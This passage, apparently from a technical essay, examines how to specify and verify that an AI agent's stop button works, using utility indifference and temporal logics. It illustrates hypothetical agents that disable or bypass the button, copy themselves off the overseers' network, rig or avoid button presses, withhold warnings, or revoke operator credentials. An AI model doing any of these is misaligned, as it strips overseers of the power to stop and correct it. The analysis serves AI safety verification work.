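**f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a].**

In the earlier example with a task worth 10 and a shutdown worth 2, misleading the programmers reduced the task's value by 1 but was still the better choice for the agent. With the correction, honest work has f = 8 and scores 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Misleading the programmers has f = 7 and scores 9 either way, so the agent works honestly. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any task value, however little, to change the probability of a press.

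The timing of the compensation matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent what it would expect to receive once it has reached a state with a shutdown button. This agent may still have an incentive to avoid those states or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

Even the corrected version has serious faults. Because the agent acts as if nobody will press the button, it will not use any resources to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands. It may also try to "manage the news". Suppose the task is worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects a score of 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The expected score given no press is then 10, so the agent builds the arm.

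The agent also has no reason to warn anyone. If searching for faults takes a little effort and a fault does not lower the task score, an indifferent agent at the pumping station will not search, because the search could only affect whether the operator presses the button. The operator therefore does not learn of the fault, even though the agent is not trying to deceive them.

*Causal indifference* replaces the condition "given that nobody presses" with an intervention. As Carey and Everitt describe it, the agent maximises the sum of its expected task score under do(no press) and its expected shutdown score under do(press). Forcing the button to stay unpressed does not change the coin, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. The agent also prepares for a press, so it avoids building machines that would ignore one. It still has no incentive to inform the human properly.

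Both kinds of indifference are properties of what the agent maximises, not of its runs. An agent with a strong motive to mislead but no opportunity may produce the same runs as an indifferent one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines a related condition on the event itself. An event is *unriggable* if, after any history, its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. This extends the independence formula from single actions to whole policies, and it compares the sets of runs that different policies would produce.

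A press that depends on honest warnings is riggable because the agent could withhold them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. To sell more drinks, it gives everybody a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this by making the reward depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. For the pumping station, the corresponding question is whether the operator would have pressed if the agent had reported honestly. Under this test, the agent gains nothing by lying, and honest warnings do not count as interference. Hudson's modified reward is also counterfactual because it scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent rejected updates.

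This method makes the reward independent of what the operator actually does, so Armstrong and O'Rourke do not recommend it where people need the real event to control the agent. For such cases, they instead make the reward depend on events that the agent can neither influence nor tell apart from the real one. In the concert example, a human checks 1% of customers at random, and the robot gains or loses reward only for those customers' drinks. Since the robot cannot predict whom the human will check, it has to treat every customer correctly.

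## Restating the requirement about single runs by making the stop command an input

The formulas for reachability and control quantify over possible futures. Lamport doubts that anyone needs such formulas to say what a system should do. He thinks that people who ask for something to be possible usually want a guarantee about what happens when someone acts, and that a condition on single runs can express this guarantee.

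### The cash machine and the meteorite

In a commentary on his 1998 paper, Lamport discusses the requirement that a bank customer should be able to withdraw money from a cash machine. He objects that mere possibility is too weak, since even someone without an account could get money if a meteorite hit the machine. Customers want a guarantee that they will receive the money if they press the right sequence of buttons. This guarantee is a response condition, which LTL can express.

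AG EF off has the same weakness. Suppose a power failure can switch off any machine at any step, including the one the agent in the bypass model has copied itself to. Adding this event to the model gives every state a path to off, so AG EF off holds even though the overseers have no more control than before.

Lamport's main objection to possibility requirements, in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025), is that knowing something might be true of a system, without knowing how probable it is, has almost no practical use. He also associates these requirements with formalisms that cannot express liveness, in which someone who cannot state that a system must do something can at least show that it might. This account of why people use possibility requirements does not fit CTL, which can express the response pattern, but his main objection does not depend on it.

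### The small models with every press recorded

In the models so far, the label "press" appears only when a command takes effect, which is why the bypass and no-press models satisfy G(press → F off). To make the command an input, we let "press" record every push of the button, whether or not it has any effect, and we let the human push or not push at every step in every state. A press in the working state now leads straight to off, even if it coincides with an escape, so the stopping state is unnecessary. In the bypassed state, the human can press but the agent carries on. In the no-press model, the human can now push the button, but it isn't wired to anything. In the declining model, the agent can either shut down or carry on after each press.

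| Model | G(press → F off), recording only presses that take effect | G(press → F off), recording every press | AG EF off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | holds | holds | holds |
| No-press | holds | fails | fails |
| Bypass | holds | fails | fails |
| Hidden-bypass | holds | fails | fails |
| Declining | fails | fails | holds |

The second and third columns use the same formula and differ only in what "press" means. With every press recorded, the formula rejects all four defective models. In the hidden-bypass model, for example, the agent can escape at the first step and the human can press at the second, after which the label "working" holds forever.

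The response condition is also stronger than reachability, AG EF off, in these models. If the human can press in every state before shutdown, and off follows every press whatever the agent does, then the human can force off from every reachable state. This is the control condition, AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off, which implies reachability.

This does not contradict the earlier proof that no trace property is equivalent to AG EF off, which still works when "press" is an input. An agent that always declines produces only some of the declining model's traces, so it has every trace property that the model has. But AG EF off holds in the declining model and fails for this agent. The response condition does not cover the possibility of shutdown in the declining model, but that shutdown depends on the agent choosing to comply, which overseers should not rely on anyway.

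For the machine that may resume after one press but always shuts down after two in a row, the condition becomes G((press ∧ X press) → F off). More generally, a designer can write the operator's whole procedure into the formula, as "if the operator follows this procedure, the system is eventually off". This requires more than ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off, which requires only that some strategy exist, and it is useful because an operator needs to know which strategy works.

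Emerson and Halpern wanted branching time for specifications that a tool turns into a program, because the tool might remove an option that people should have. If presses are inputs, the tool cannot remove them, so it cannot produce the no-press model. It could still produce a system that is off from the start. The trace property ¬off W press, "the system is not off before someone presses", rules this out, but it also forbids crashes and agent-initiated shutdowns before a press.

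This assumes that the model allows a press in every state. A modeller who forgets to include presses in some state gets the earlier, trivial result again. Lamport accepts checking possibility properties as a way to find such errors. He came to this view after learning that Bob Kurshan, whom he calls "a very reasonable person", regularly used a model checker to verify them.

In the book, Lamport recommends an easier version of this check. To find out whether P is possible, one uses a tool to try to prove that P never happens, and a counterexample shows that P can happen. For a stop button, one would try to prove G ¬press and G ¬off, and both attempts should fail. He prefers this to checking that P is *always* possible because most people, himself included, spend too little time on such checks and are more likely to do an easy one. But the easy check establishes only EF off, which the bypass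 model satisfies.

### Separating the channel from the response

If nobody presses during a run, the run satisfies G(press → F off) whatever the agent has done to the button. A designer can deal with this by splitting the requirement in two:

- **G intact**: the stop channel is in working order at every step.
- **G((press ∧ intact) → F off)**: a press leads to shutdown if the channel is in working order.

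Together these imply G(press → F off). The first is a safety property, specifically an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. If the agent disables the button at midnight, the run violates G intact then, even if nobody presses the button before morning. A log that records "intact" can therefore show tampering that would not appear in an ordinary log. The split also means that one team can verify that the agent's permissions never let it alter the channel, while another verifies that the shutdown program works when it receives a command.

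In his book, Lamport gives "always possible" two readings, corresponding to availability and reachability. G intact expresses availability, so it rules out the case where the button doesn't work for an hour until the agent replaces a fuse. Most overseers would want to rule this out, because an agent can do a lot in an hour.

### Lamport's method for proving possibility

An engineer may still want to prove AG EF off, if only to check the model. Lamport shows how to do this with linear-time tools, even though no linear-time formula can express "always possible". The method applies to specifications that consist of a starting condition, a rule for which steps the system may take, and fairness conditions.

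The *closure* of a specification contains every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued to a legal run. A specification is *machine closed* if its closure is exactly what the starting condition and step rule allow, which means that its fairness conditions do not exclude any finite beginning these allow. Lamport's book gives a counterexample in which a lock's step rule lets waiting processes enter in any order, but an added condition requires them to enter in order of arrival. This condition excludes finite beginnings in which a later arrival enters first, so the specification is not machine closed.

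The same mistake can hide an escape. Suppose someone adds "off eventually occurs" to the bypass model as if it were a fairness condition. No run that begins with an escape can satisfy it, so the specification excludes all such runs. "Always possibly off" and G(press → F off) then both hold, even though the step rule still lets the agent escape. A test for machine closure would expose the problem.

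To prove that P is always possible, Lamport's method has three steps:

1. Choose some "helpful" steps from those the system may take.
2. Prove that P occurs again and again in any run that from some point on takes only helpful steps, and takes them fairly.
3. Prove that these extra conditions exclude no finite beginning.

Every finite beginning of a run then has a continuation in which P occurs. If the original specification is machine closed, the run can continue after P and also satisfy the system's fairness conditions.

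Lamport's example has two whole numbers, x and y, which both start at 0. At each step the system raises or lowers x by 1 or, if x is 0, may instead raise or lower y by 1. It is always possible for y to reach 17, but not inevitable, because x might grow for ever. The helpful steps move x towards 0 and, once x is 0, move y towards 17. From x = 3 and y = 20, three steps bring x to 0 and three more bring y to 17. A weak fairness condition ensures that the system keeps taking helpful steps while any are available.

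In the intact model, the helpful step is the human pressing the stop button while the agent is working. The proof assumes, as a fairness condition, that the human eventually does this. Real overseers may not, but that doesn't affect the result, because the proof uses the condition only to show that a continuation exists.

The choice of helpful steps also shows whose cooperation a shutdown needs, a use Lamport does not discuss. In the intact model, the proof restricts only the human's choices. In the declining model, it must also restrict the agent to complying, so it proves reachability but not control. In the bypass model, no choice of helpful steps works because no step leads out of the bypassed state. A proof establishes control as well as reachability if it restricts only the human and its fairness conditions place no requirements on the agent.

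The method grew out of an earlier one for *nonZenoness*, the condition that it is always possible for time to advance, which matters for shutdown deadlines. Lamport's book represents time as a variable and enforces an upper limit on a delay by not letting time pass the limit until the required event has happened. If a modeller uses this technique in the bypass model to enforce "off within two seconds of a press", and the human presses after the agent has escaped, the model's clock stops two seconds after the press. The model then meets the deadline requirement even though the agent stays on. A check for nonZenoness would reveal the error.

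### Nain and Vardi on what a trace should record

Recording every press also means that the hidden-bypass and intact models no longer have the same traces. Their traces matched earlier only because failed presses were left out.

Nain and Vardi (2009), in *Trace Semantics is Fully Abstract*, challenge the belief that linear time is not expressive enough to describe how processes behave. A semantics is "fully abstract" if it treats two processes as equal exactly when no surrounding system can tell them apart. Vardi (2011), in *Branching vs. Linear Time*, bases the argument on three principles:

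- The basic test of whether two processes are equivalent is whether any surrounding system can tell them apart.
- The description of a process must specify all relevant aspects of its behaviour.
- Anything observable about a process must appear in its inputs and outputs.

Vardi applies these principles to transducers, machines with internal states that read inputs and produce outputs. The principles lead to a single notion of equivalence, based on traces rather than trees.

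A standard objection to trace equivalence compares two coffee machines. In RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Modeling Concurrent and Probabilistic Systems* (2009), one machine always offers coffee after the customer inserts a coin, while the other sometimes accepts the coin and then refuses to provide coffee. Both have the same traces: nothing, a coin, or a coin followed by coffee. The slides conclude that trace equivalence is inadequate because it doesn't capture the refusal. By Vardi's second principle, however, the description of the machines is at fault because it omits what happens when a customer asks for coffee and gets none.

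Making the stop command an input corrects the same fault in the hidden-bypass model. That model's traces now include a press followed by "working" forever, which the intact model never produces. A human who presses after the escape can tell the two systems apart, so by Vardi's first principle they are not equivalent.

Recording every press does not remove all such cases. One version of the declining agent decides afresh after each press, while another may at some point secretly commit to declining every later press. Both produce the same traces, because the first might also decline every press from some point on. But AG EF off holds only for the first, because the second cannot reach off once it has committed.

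Both agents violate G(press → F off), so this difference matters little for obedience, but it matters more if the overseers plan to keep pressing until the agent gives in. In that case, adding probabilities to the description would help. If the first agent complies with each press with a fixed positive probability, persistent pressing stops it with probability 1, whereas the second may already have committed itself to staying on.

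*What is branching time semantics and why to use it?* argues for branching-time semantics over equivalences based on some notion of what is observable. The hidden-bypass model illustrates one advantage. Bisimulation distinguished it from the intact model even when the traces recorded only successful presses, while trace equivalence did so only after someone thought to record failed presses too. If overseers later add a second stop channel, an engineer who relies on traces has to check again whether they record everything relevant.

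### "Channel intact" is a claim about the future

The invariant G intact looks like an ordinary statement about single runs, but the label "intact" may contain a claim about what would happen in a run that never takes place. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* provides an example. In its basic model, an assistant can act at once, wait for human approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human replies ON or OFF. The off-switch is functional in state S under this definition:

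**ButtonFunctional(S) = 1 if f(S, w(a), OFF) is a shutdown state, and 0 otherwise.**

Here w(a) means that the assistant waits for approval before taking action a, and f gives the next state. The definition therefore depends on what would happen if the assistant waited and the human replied OFF. If the assistant acts without waiting, or the human replies ON, the run continues and the transition that defines ButtonFunctional never occurs.

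The paper defines the shutdown states as all those that result either from the assistant's OFF action or from waiting and receiving the reply OFF. Taken literally, this means every switch counts as functional, because f(S, w(a), OFF) is a shutdown state even if the switch is broken and the assistant is still running. To fix this, a designer has to say independently which states count as off, for instance those in which the assistant takes no further action.

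With that repair, the paper's second-highest priority for the assistant, after deference, is a *switch-access preservation* term:

**U<sub>2</sub> = −|E<sub>b</sub>[ButtonFunctional] − E<sub>b′</sub>[ButtonFunctional]|**

Here b and b′ are the assistant's beliefs about the state before and after a move. If a move lowers the believed probability that the switch works from 0.9 to 0.4, the penalty is 0.5. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a repair that raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.9 receives the same penalty. An assistant that starts with a broken switch and leaves it broken receives no penalty. The term therefore discourages sabotage but does not express G intact, and it also discourages the upkeep that Soares and colleagues wanted.

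For an assistant that acts over many steps, the paper adds a two-part condition on switch interference. First, the assistant must not disable, hide or press the switch. This is an ordinary safety property if those events have labels. Second, it must not raise the expected loss of control above what it would be if the assistant did nothing. This part compares a move with an alternative the assistant did not take, so even a framework built around preserving the switch needs more than a condition on each run.

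A designer can avoid hypothetical transitions by defining "intact" in terms of present facts, for example that the wire is connected, the shutdown program is running and the agent has no permission to alter either. These facts are easy to log, but they guarantee a working stop command only if the list is complete. An agent that copies itself to another machine can leave the wire, the program and the permissions untouched. G intact then holds throughout, and only the response condition fails, if "off" means the copy has stopped too.

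The alternative is to define "intact" as "a press now would lead to off", which covers every kind of escape. But like the label "off is reachable", this definition requires the analysis that the invariant seemed to avoid. According to an undecidability proof in the same paper, no procedure can do this analysis for every possible agent.

Lamport's own logic, TLA, already contains a little of this kind of reasoning. In *TLA+ in Practice and Theory*, pron points out that "enabled" counts as a condition on one state, although its definition refers to both the current state and a possible next one. In his book, Lamport goes further and expresses "P is always eventually possible" by requiring that, in every reachable state, some sequence of the program's steps leading to a state where P holds be enabled. This means the same as AG EF P but, like his 1998 definition, has to be written separately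 for each program. Linear time can therefore express possible futures, but only by including them in the conditions on states.

### What a free input assumes about the human

Treating the press as a free input means assuming that an AI agent cannot prevent it, which is part of what corrigibility requires. How strong this assumption is depends on which event "press" refers to.

| What "press" records | Failures that G(press → F off) detects | What the model still assumes |
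|---|---|---|
| A command that takes effect | the agent ignores a registered command | commands can register |
| Every push of the button | also a dead button or an escape | the human can reach the button |
| Every decision to stop the agent | also a locked door or revoked credentials | the agent has not manipulated the decision |
| Every decision to stop that an honestly informed human would make | also concealment and deception | the modeller knows what that human would decide |

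Each row detects more failures than the one above. The first three rows refer to events that occur in a run, though a decision is harder to log than a press. The fourth refers to a decision that the human may never make, so checking it requires a comparison with another run or a causal model. At the pumping station, an agent that always reports "all clear" satisfies the response condition for every actual press.

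Modelling the operator's habits does not solve this problem within the response condition. If we model the operator as pressing only after a warning, "press" is no longer a free input. An agent that never gives a warning then never receives a stop command, and G(press → F off) again holds trivially. If "press" remains free, a successful check shows that the agent obeys every possible pattern of presses, but not how the agent affects which pattern occurs.

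A related problem arises when a specification makes the requirements on the agent depend on how people behave. pron describes a server that must return half of any even number it receives, with no requirement on its output for odd numbers. If the specification is "if all inputs are even, all outputs are correct", a server that gives a wrong output at the second step still satisfies it if the tenth input is odd. A stricter version requires the outputs to be correct for as long as the inputs are even.

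A shutdown contract might similarly promise obedience if operators always use valid credentials. Under the plain "if", an operator's mistake next month would excuse a refusal today. pron considers the plain version good enough in practice, because it is hard to write a realistic system that knows about future mistakes. But an AI agent that can cause the mistake may not need to predict it. It could refuse a command today and revoke the operator's credentials tomorrow. The stricter version would count today's refusal as a violation, but it would excuse an agent that revoked the credentials first. The condition should therefore mention only things that the agent cannot influence.

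### Which readings survive

| Reading | Condition on single runs, with "press" as an input | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | G(press → F off) | nothing |
| Availability | G intact | ways to disable the channel that the definition of "intact" omits |
| Reachability | no equivalent, though G(press → F off) implies it | shutdowns that depend on luck or on the agent's cooperation |
| Control | if the operator follows a stated procedure, the system is eventually off | strategies that exist but that the specification does not name |
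| Independence | none | the agent's influence on whether anyone presses |
| Upkeep | G(broken → F repaired) | systems the agent builds, unless they have their own "press" and "off" labels |

Lamport's restatement is a better requirement on a stop button than AG EF off for obedience and control. It rejects the declining agent and the lucky power failure, both of which AG EF off accepts, and engineers can write it in LTL, which most tools for specifying AI agents already use. For availability, its adequacy depends on how "intact" is defined. AG EF off remains useful for checking the model and for finding states from which off cannot be reached. The restatement does not capture independence, because making the stop command a free input removes from the specification the influence that independence is meant to limit.

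## Proving the requirement on a model, and keeping it when the system changes

To check AG EF off, a model checker first finds the states that satisfy EF off, then the states from which the system can never leave that set.

To find the states in the bypass model that satisfy EF off, the checker starts with the set {off} and repeatedly adds any state that has a transition into the set. It first adds stopping, which leads to off, and then working, which leads to stopping. It never adds bypassed, because that state's only transition leads back to itself. The result is {off, stopping, working}.

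For AG, the checker shrinks this set by repeatedly removing any state with a transition that leaves the set. It removes working, because the agent can move from there to bypassed. Stopping and off remain, because neither leads outside the set. AG EF off therefore holds in stopping and off but fails in working, where the system starts. In the intact model, the set for EF off contains all three states, so the checker removes none.

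### Counterexamples

A single run can prove that G(press → F off) fails. In the declining model, the human presses, the agent declines, and this repeats forever. A tool can print such a run as a short list of states with a loop at the end.

No single run can prove that AG EF off fails. The step from working to bypassed shows that the agent can escape, but not that off is unreachable from bypassed. The proof also needs a set of states that includes bypassed, excludes off, and has no transition leading out. In the bypass model this set is {bypassed}.

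In a realistic model, the set may contain millions of states, so an engineer needs a description such as "a copy of the agent is running outside the overseers' network" instead of a list. The engineer then checks that the description is true after the escape, that every later step keeps it true, and that the system is never off while it is true.

When a check succeeds, the checker can also provide evidence by assigning each reachable state a number. Off gets 0, and every other state has a transition to a state with a lower number. In the intact model, stopping gets 1 and working gets 2. Anyone can verify these numbers one state at a time without trusting the checker.

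### What checking costs in each logic

Let m be the size of the model, counting states and transitions, and n the length of the formula. Vardi (2008) reports that checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to m × n, while checking an LTL formula takes time m × 2<sup>O(n)</sup>. The LTL checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate the formula, then looks for a run of the model that the automaton accepts. The exponential factor arises because the automaton's size can be exponential in n.

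| Logic | Worst-case time | Shutdown requirement that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | m × n | reachability |
| LTL | m × 2<sup>O(n)</sup> | obedience |
| CTL* | m × 2<sup>O(n)</sup> | permanent shutdown after a press, together with reachability |
| ATL, where players see the state | m × n | control |
| ATL, with one operator who sees part of the state and remembers it | exponential in m | control from a control panel |
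| ATL, with several such operators who see different things | no algorithm works in general | joint control |
| HyperLTL with k traces, all under ∀ | m<sup>k</sup> × 2<sup>O(n)</sup> | "same fault, same decision", with k = 2 |
| HyperLTL with ∀ followed by ∃ | exponential in m | comparison with an honest run |

Checking takes more computation when the operator has partial information, because the checker has to track what the operator knows. An operator who cannot see which machine the agent is on knows only a set of states the system might be in, and a model with 1,000 states has 2<sup>1000</sup> such sets. Limiting what the agent can see also adds computation. In *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi show that checking against every environment that sees only part of the state takes time exponential in the size of the system, compared with polynomial time if the environments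 see everything.

In HyperLTL, the order of the quantifiers also affects how much work checking takes. To check "same fault, same decision" on a model with 1,000 states, a tool runs two copies side by side and examines up to a million pairs of states. If the formula instead requires every run to have a matching run, the standard method tracks the set of states the matching run could be in, and there can again be up to 2<sup>1000</sup> such sets.

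A designer may also want to know, before building anything, whether any system could meet a specification. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (Beutner, Carral and colleagues, 2022) studies this question for HyperLTL formulas with ∀ followed by ∃, for which it is undecidable in general. In one of its examples, each trace describes an agent that receives data exactly once and sends it on at the next step, and whenever an agent sends, some other agent must be receiving. Each agent therefore needs another that receives one step later, so only an infinite set of traces satisfies the specification, and a tool that tries ever larger finite sets will never find a solution.

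These bounds depend on how one measures the model. *Easy Yet Hard*, an overview of model checking for CTL and ATL, shows that the difficulty of a problem changes with how one represents the input or measures its size. In ATL, for example, m counts combinations of moves, so ten players with two moves each have 1,024 combinations in every state.

### Vardi's argument about cost

The bounds suggest that CTL is much easier to check than LTL. In *Linear vs. Branching Time*, Vardi (1998) calls this advantage "perhaps illusory" and argues that linear-time verification is no harder in many settings and often easier.

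Formulas are usually short, so exponential growth in n may be manageable. The automaton that accepts violations of G(press → F off) needs only two states. It stays in the first until it nondeterministically selects a press as the one the agent will ignore, then moves to the second, where it remains as long as the system is not off.

Another reason is that m can grow exponentially with the length of the program, and so can any running time proportional to m. A program with 30 yes-or-no variables can have 2<sup>30</sup> states, or about a billion. For programs made of several processes running side by side, Harel, Kupferman and Vardi (2002) report that LTL and CTL checking are both PSPACE-complete, even for a fixed formula. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, so checking a formula in either logic may require searching the whole state space.

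CTL can even be harder to check than LTL. Kupferman and Vardi show that when the system must satisfy its specification in every possible environment, the LTL problem remains PSPACE-complete but the CTL problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, so checking CTL provably needs exponential time in the worst case.

These arguments matter less for AG EF off, which LTL cannot express, than for requirements that an engineer can write in both logics. Kupferman and Vardi's method for "always possibly" formulas also avoids the higher computation time, because its running time is linear in the size of the model even when the environment is arbitrary. Computation time is therefore a poor reason to replace AG EF off with an LTL formula that means something else.

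The choice of tool may be a bigger obstacle. Of the tools Vardi described in 2008, Spin checks LTL, while Cadence's version of SMV checks both logics. PSL, an industrial standard for specifying hardware, is based on LTL. In *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), Vardi says that PSL's branching-time extension was a concession to IBM, whose own language had lost the technical contest. By contrast, one of the first two papers on model checking, by Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, used the branching logic from Lamport's 1980 paper, although Lamport had judged that logic unsuitable for concurrent programs.

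### Measured times

*Performance Evaluation of Specification Types in NuSMV* (Mirea, 2026) compares how long NuSMV, a model checker that accepts both CTL and LTL, takes to check equivalent specifications in the two logics. The test models were a pipeline scheduler, a protocol that keeps processors' caches consistent, and a protocol for sharing a hardware bus. Mirea enlarged each model step by step and took the median of five runs.

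| Property | Size of model | CTL | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two processors can write at once | 20 processors | 4.4 s | 13.3 s |
| A request stays active until the bus is granted | 10 bus devices | 23.8 s | 119.7 s |
| Every request leads to completion, then to idle | 15 pipelines | 1.6 s | 2.2 s |
| Every request leads to completion, then to idle | 18 pipelines | 14.0 s | 3.6 s |

CTL was usually faster, probably because NuSMV checks an LTL formula by building an automaton and then running a CTL check on the enlarged model. The pipeline property is the most relevant to shutdown because it has the same form as "every press leads to off". For this property, CTL was faster with 15 pipelines but almost four times slower with 18, so results for small models did not predict those for larger ones. The models are academic examples, and Mirea compared only properties that both logics can express,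 which excludes AG EF off.

Mirea also tested *bounded model checking*, which searches for violations only within a fixed number of steps. It can find a violation of a safety property but cannot rule out a later one. For AG EF off, a bounded search alone can neither prove nor disprove the property. It may miss an escape that occurs beyond the limit, and a state with no path to off within 20 steps may still have one with 21. Bounded checking can also be slower. In the test with 20 processors, the LTL search of only seven steps took 87 seconds, while the full check took 13 seconds.

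### Agents that have been modified

All the algorithms above need a finite model, and an agent that can write and run programs may not have one. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi considers an agent that an attacker has modified in an unknown way, and proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

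The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this. Given any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and does nothing else unless P stops, in which case it commits a violation. A procedure that could decide, for every such agent, whether it ever commits a violation would also solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. The same construction works for AG EF off if the agent enters the bypassed state when P stops.

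Nayebi shows that the question remains undecidable even when the verifier can consult transcripts of oversight protocols such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that can verify every agent, but engineers may still be able to verify a particular one. Nayebi suggests restricting the kinds of agent, accepting statistical guarantees, or relying on incentives, detection and response, but expects that people will not accept the first option.

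Engineers can also verify the agent's surroundings rather than the agent. For example, a small controller outside the agent can manage its power supply and network access. The controller has finitely many states, and a model checker can allow for the agent sending it any command at any time. A proof that humans can always shut the agent down then covers every agent the controller can contain, including a modified one, so engineers don't have to predict what the agent will do. The proof doesn't cover an agent that bypasses the controller, so its reliability depends on how completely the model lists the ways an agent could do that.

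The question becomes decidable if the verifier checks only the first H steps. Nayebi states that a randomised procedure can then decide, in polynomial time, whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. An auditor could also verify the answer without seeing the agent's weights or its users' logs.

The finite question is decidable because a verifier can in principle try every sequence of coin tosses and replies within H steps, but the claim about speed looks too strong. Consider an agent that tosses a coin to set each variable in a logical formula and misbehaves only if the resulting values make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is exactly zero if and only if no assignment makes the formula true, and nobody knows an efficient randomised test for whether such an assignment exists. With 100 variables and one bad combination, the probability is 2<sup>−100</sup>, which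 is far too small to detect by sampling. Sampling can efficiently support the weaker conclusion that the probability is probably below some threshold, such as one in a thousand. Neither the exact result nor the sampled one covers an agent that first misbehaves at step H + 1.

### Removing behaviour

Engineers often verify a model that leaves many choices open, then write software that makes some of those choices. Computer scientists call this *refinement*. Retraining an agent can have a similar effect if it stops doing things it used to do.

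A trace property still holds when traces are removed, so refinement preserves G(press → F off). It may not preserve AG EF off, as deleting the press transition from the intact model showed.

The CTL formulas that always remain true when behaviour is removed are the *universal* formulas, such as AG(press → AF off), in which every path quantifier is A and any negations apply only to labels. Each A requires something of every path, so removing paths cannot make a true formula false. Removing behaviour can break a formula such as EF off, but adding behaviour cannot. AG EF off contains both quantifiers, and either kind of change can break it.

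Kupferman and Vardi use *simulation*, a one-sided version of bisimulation, to explain why universal formulas survive. A loose model simulates an implementation if it can match each of the implementation's steps, with the same labels, forever. In the game used earlier to test bisimulation, the challenger may now move only in the implementation. The implementation then satisfies every universal formula that the loose model satisfies. The intact model simulates both the no-press model and the hidden-bypass model, yet AG EF off fails in both. Showing that an implementation stays within an approved model therefore does not prove that shutdown remains possible.

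If the human has a strategy that works against everything the agent can do, the same strategy works against an agent with fewer options. But the human can lose control if some of their own options are removed.

In HyperLTL, the trace quantifiers play the same role as A and E. "Same fault, same decision" uses only ∀, so it still holds when traces are removed. The formula that compares each run with an honest one can fail, because retraining might remove the matching honest run. The prefix-extension condition can fail for the same reason.

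Every k-safety hyperproperty still holds after a change that only removes possible runs, whatever language expresses it. If a few logs from the changed system prove a violation, the original system could have produced the same logs, so it was already in violation. A limit on the average over all runs can fail after such a change. If a system takes either 0.1 or 1.5 seconds to shut down, the mean of the two times is 0.8 seconds, which meets a one-second limit. Removing the fast runs raises the mean to 1.5 seconds, which exceeds the limit.

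| Requirement | After removing behaviour | After adding behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| G(press → F off) | survives | can fail |
| EF off | can fail | survives |
| AG EF off | can fail | can fail |
| AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off | survives if only the agent loses options | can fail |
| "Same fault, same decision" | survives | can fail |
| Comparison with an honest run | can fail | can fail |

Designers can protect AG EF off by stating which transitions an implementation must keep. Kupferman and Vardi mention the *modal transition systems* of Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen, which divide transitions into those an implementation may have and those it must have. In the intact model, the designer would require working → stopping and stopping → off, and only permit the agent to keep working. Every implementation that follows these rules satisfies AG EF off, because the required transitions lead from every state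 to off.

### Verifying a system part by part

Engineers often have to verify components separately because combining them multiplies their numbers of states. Ten components with 100 states each have 1,000 states in total, but the combined system can have 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>.

A result about one component is useful only if it remains true once the others are running. Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, built a method around the universal subset of CTL, whose formulas make claims about all possible executions. These formulas remain true because the other components can restrict what a component does but cannot give it new behaviour.

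Vardi complains that CTL in general does not lend itself to this kind of reasoning, and AG EF off illustrates the problem. Suppose an agent can shut down either by finishing its current jobs first or by cutting its connections at once. A privacy filter blocks the first route because finishing the jobs might send out personal data. A database guard blocks the second because cutting a connection might corrupt records. AG EF off holds with either safeguard alone but fails with both, because no path then leads to off. The trace properties that the safeguards enforce, "no data leaves" and "no connection breaks", still hold in the combined system.

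A common way to verify components separately is to prove that each one meets its guarantee whenever its environment meets certain assumptions. Kupferman and Vardi point out that earlier automatic methods depend on simulation and so cannot handle formulas that require a path to exist. They instead check the formula "assumption → guarantee" against every possible environment. This works for any CTL formula, but "if the filter behaves, shutdown is always possible" is no longer a plain "always possibly" formula, so their linear-time method does not apply directly.

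The assumption concerns what the rest of the system does on each run, so it may be more natural to write it in LTL and the guarantee in CTL. Vardi's algorithm for this combination runs in time linear in the size of the component and of the guarantee, but doubly exponential in the length of the assumption. Ignoring constants, an assumption of length 3 contributes a factor of 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, while one of length 5 contributes 2<sup>32</sup>, or about four billion. Assumptions therefore have to be very short.

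### What to check after retraining or replacement

Retraining an agent usually changes its choices but not the actions available to it, which depend on its tools and permissions. If the model leaves all the agent's choices open, a proof of obedience or control still holds after retraining, provided the retrained agent cannot do anything the model omits. Engineers then need to check the agent's tools, permissions and network access against the model, but not analyse its new weights.

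A proof of AG EF off may not hold after retraining, even if the agent's permissions stay the same. For example, the formula fails if retraining turns the declining model's agent into one that always declines. Engineers can avoid this problem by proving control instead.

Independence needs new evidence after every retraining. Figures for how often operators press the button after a warning are based on the old agent's warnings. The new agent may word its warnings differently or be more persuasive, so the same operators may respond in a different way.

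If engineers replace the stop mechanism, obedience still holds as long as the old model simulates the new mechanism and the model records every press, including those that fail. For AG EF off, they also have to show that the new mechanism keeps the required transitions, or else check the whole system again. If they add a tool, they have to recheck every requirement in the table except EF off, because the tool may open an escape route.

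### Supervisors that keep shutdown reachable

Engineers can use *supervisory control theory* to build AG EF off into the design instead of checking it after each change. In this theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, a supervisor watches a system and can block its *controllable* events, such as a robot starting a new job, but not its *uncontrollable* ones, such as a machine breaking down. The designer marks certain states as goals, and the supervised system is *nonblocking* if every reachable state has a path to a marked state. If off is the only marked state, nonblocking is equivalent to AG EF off.

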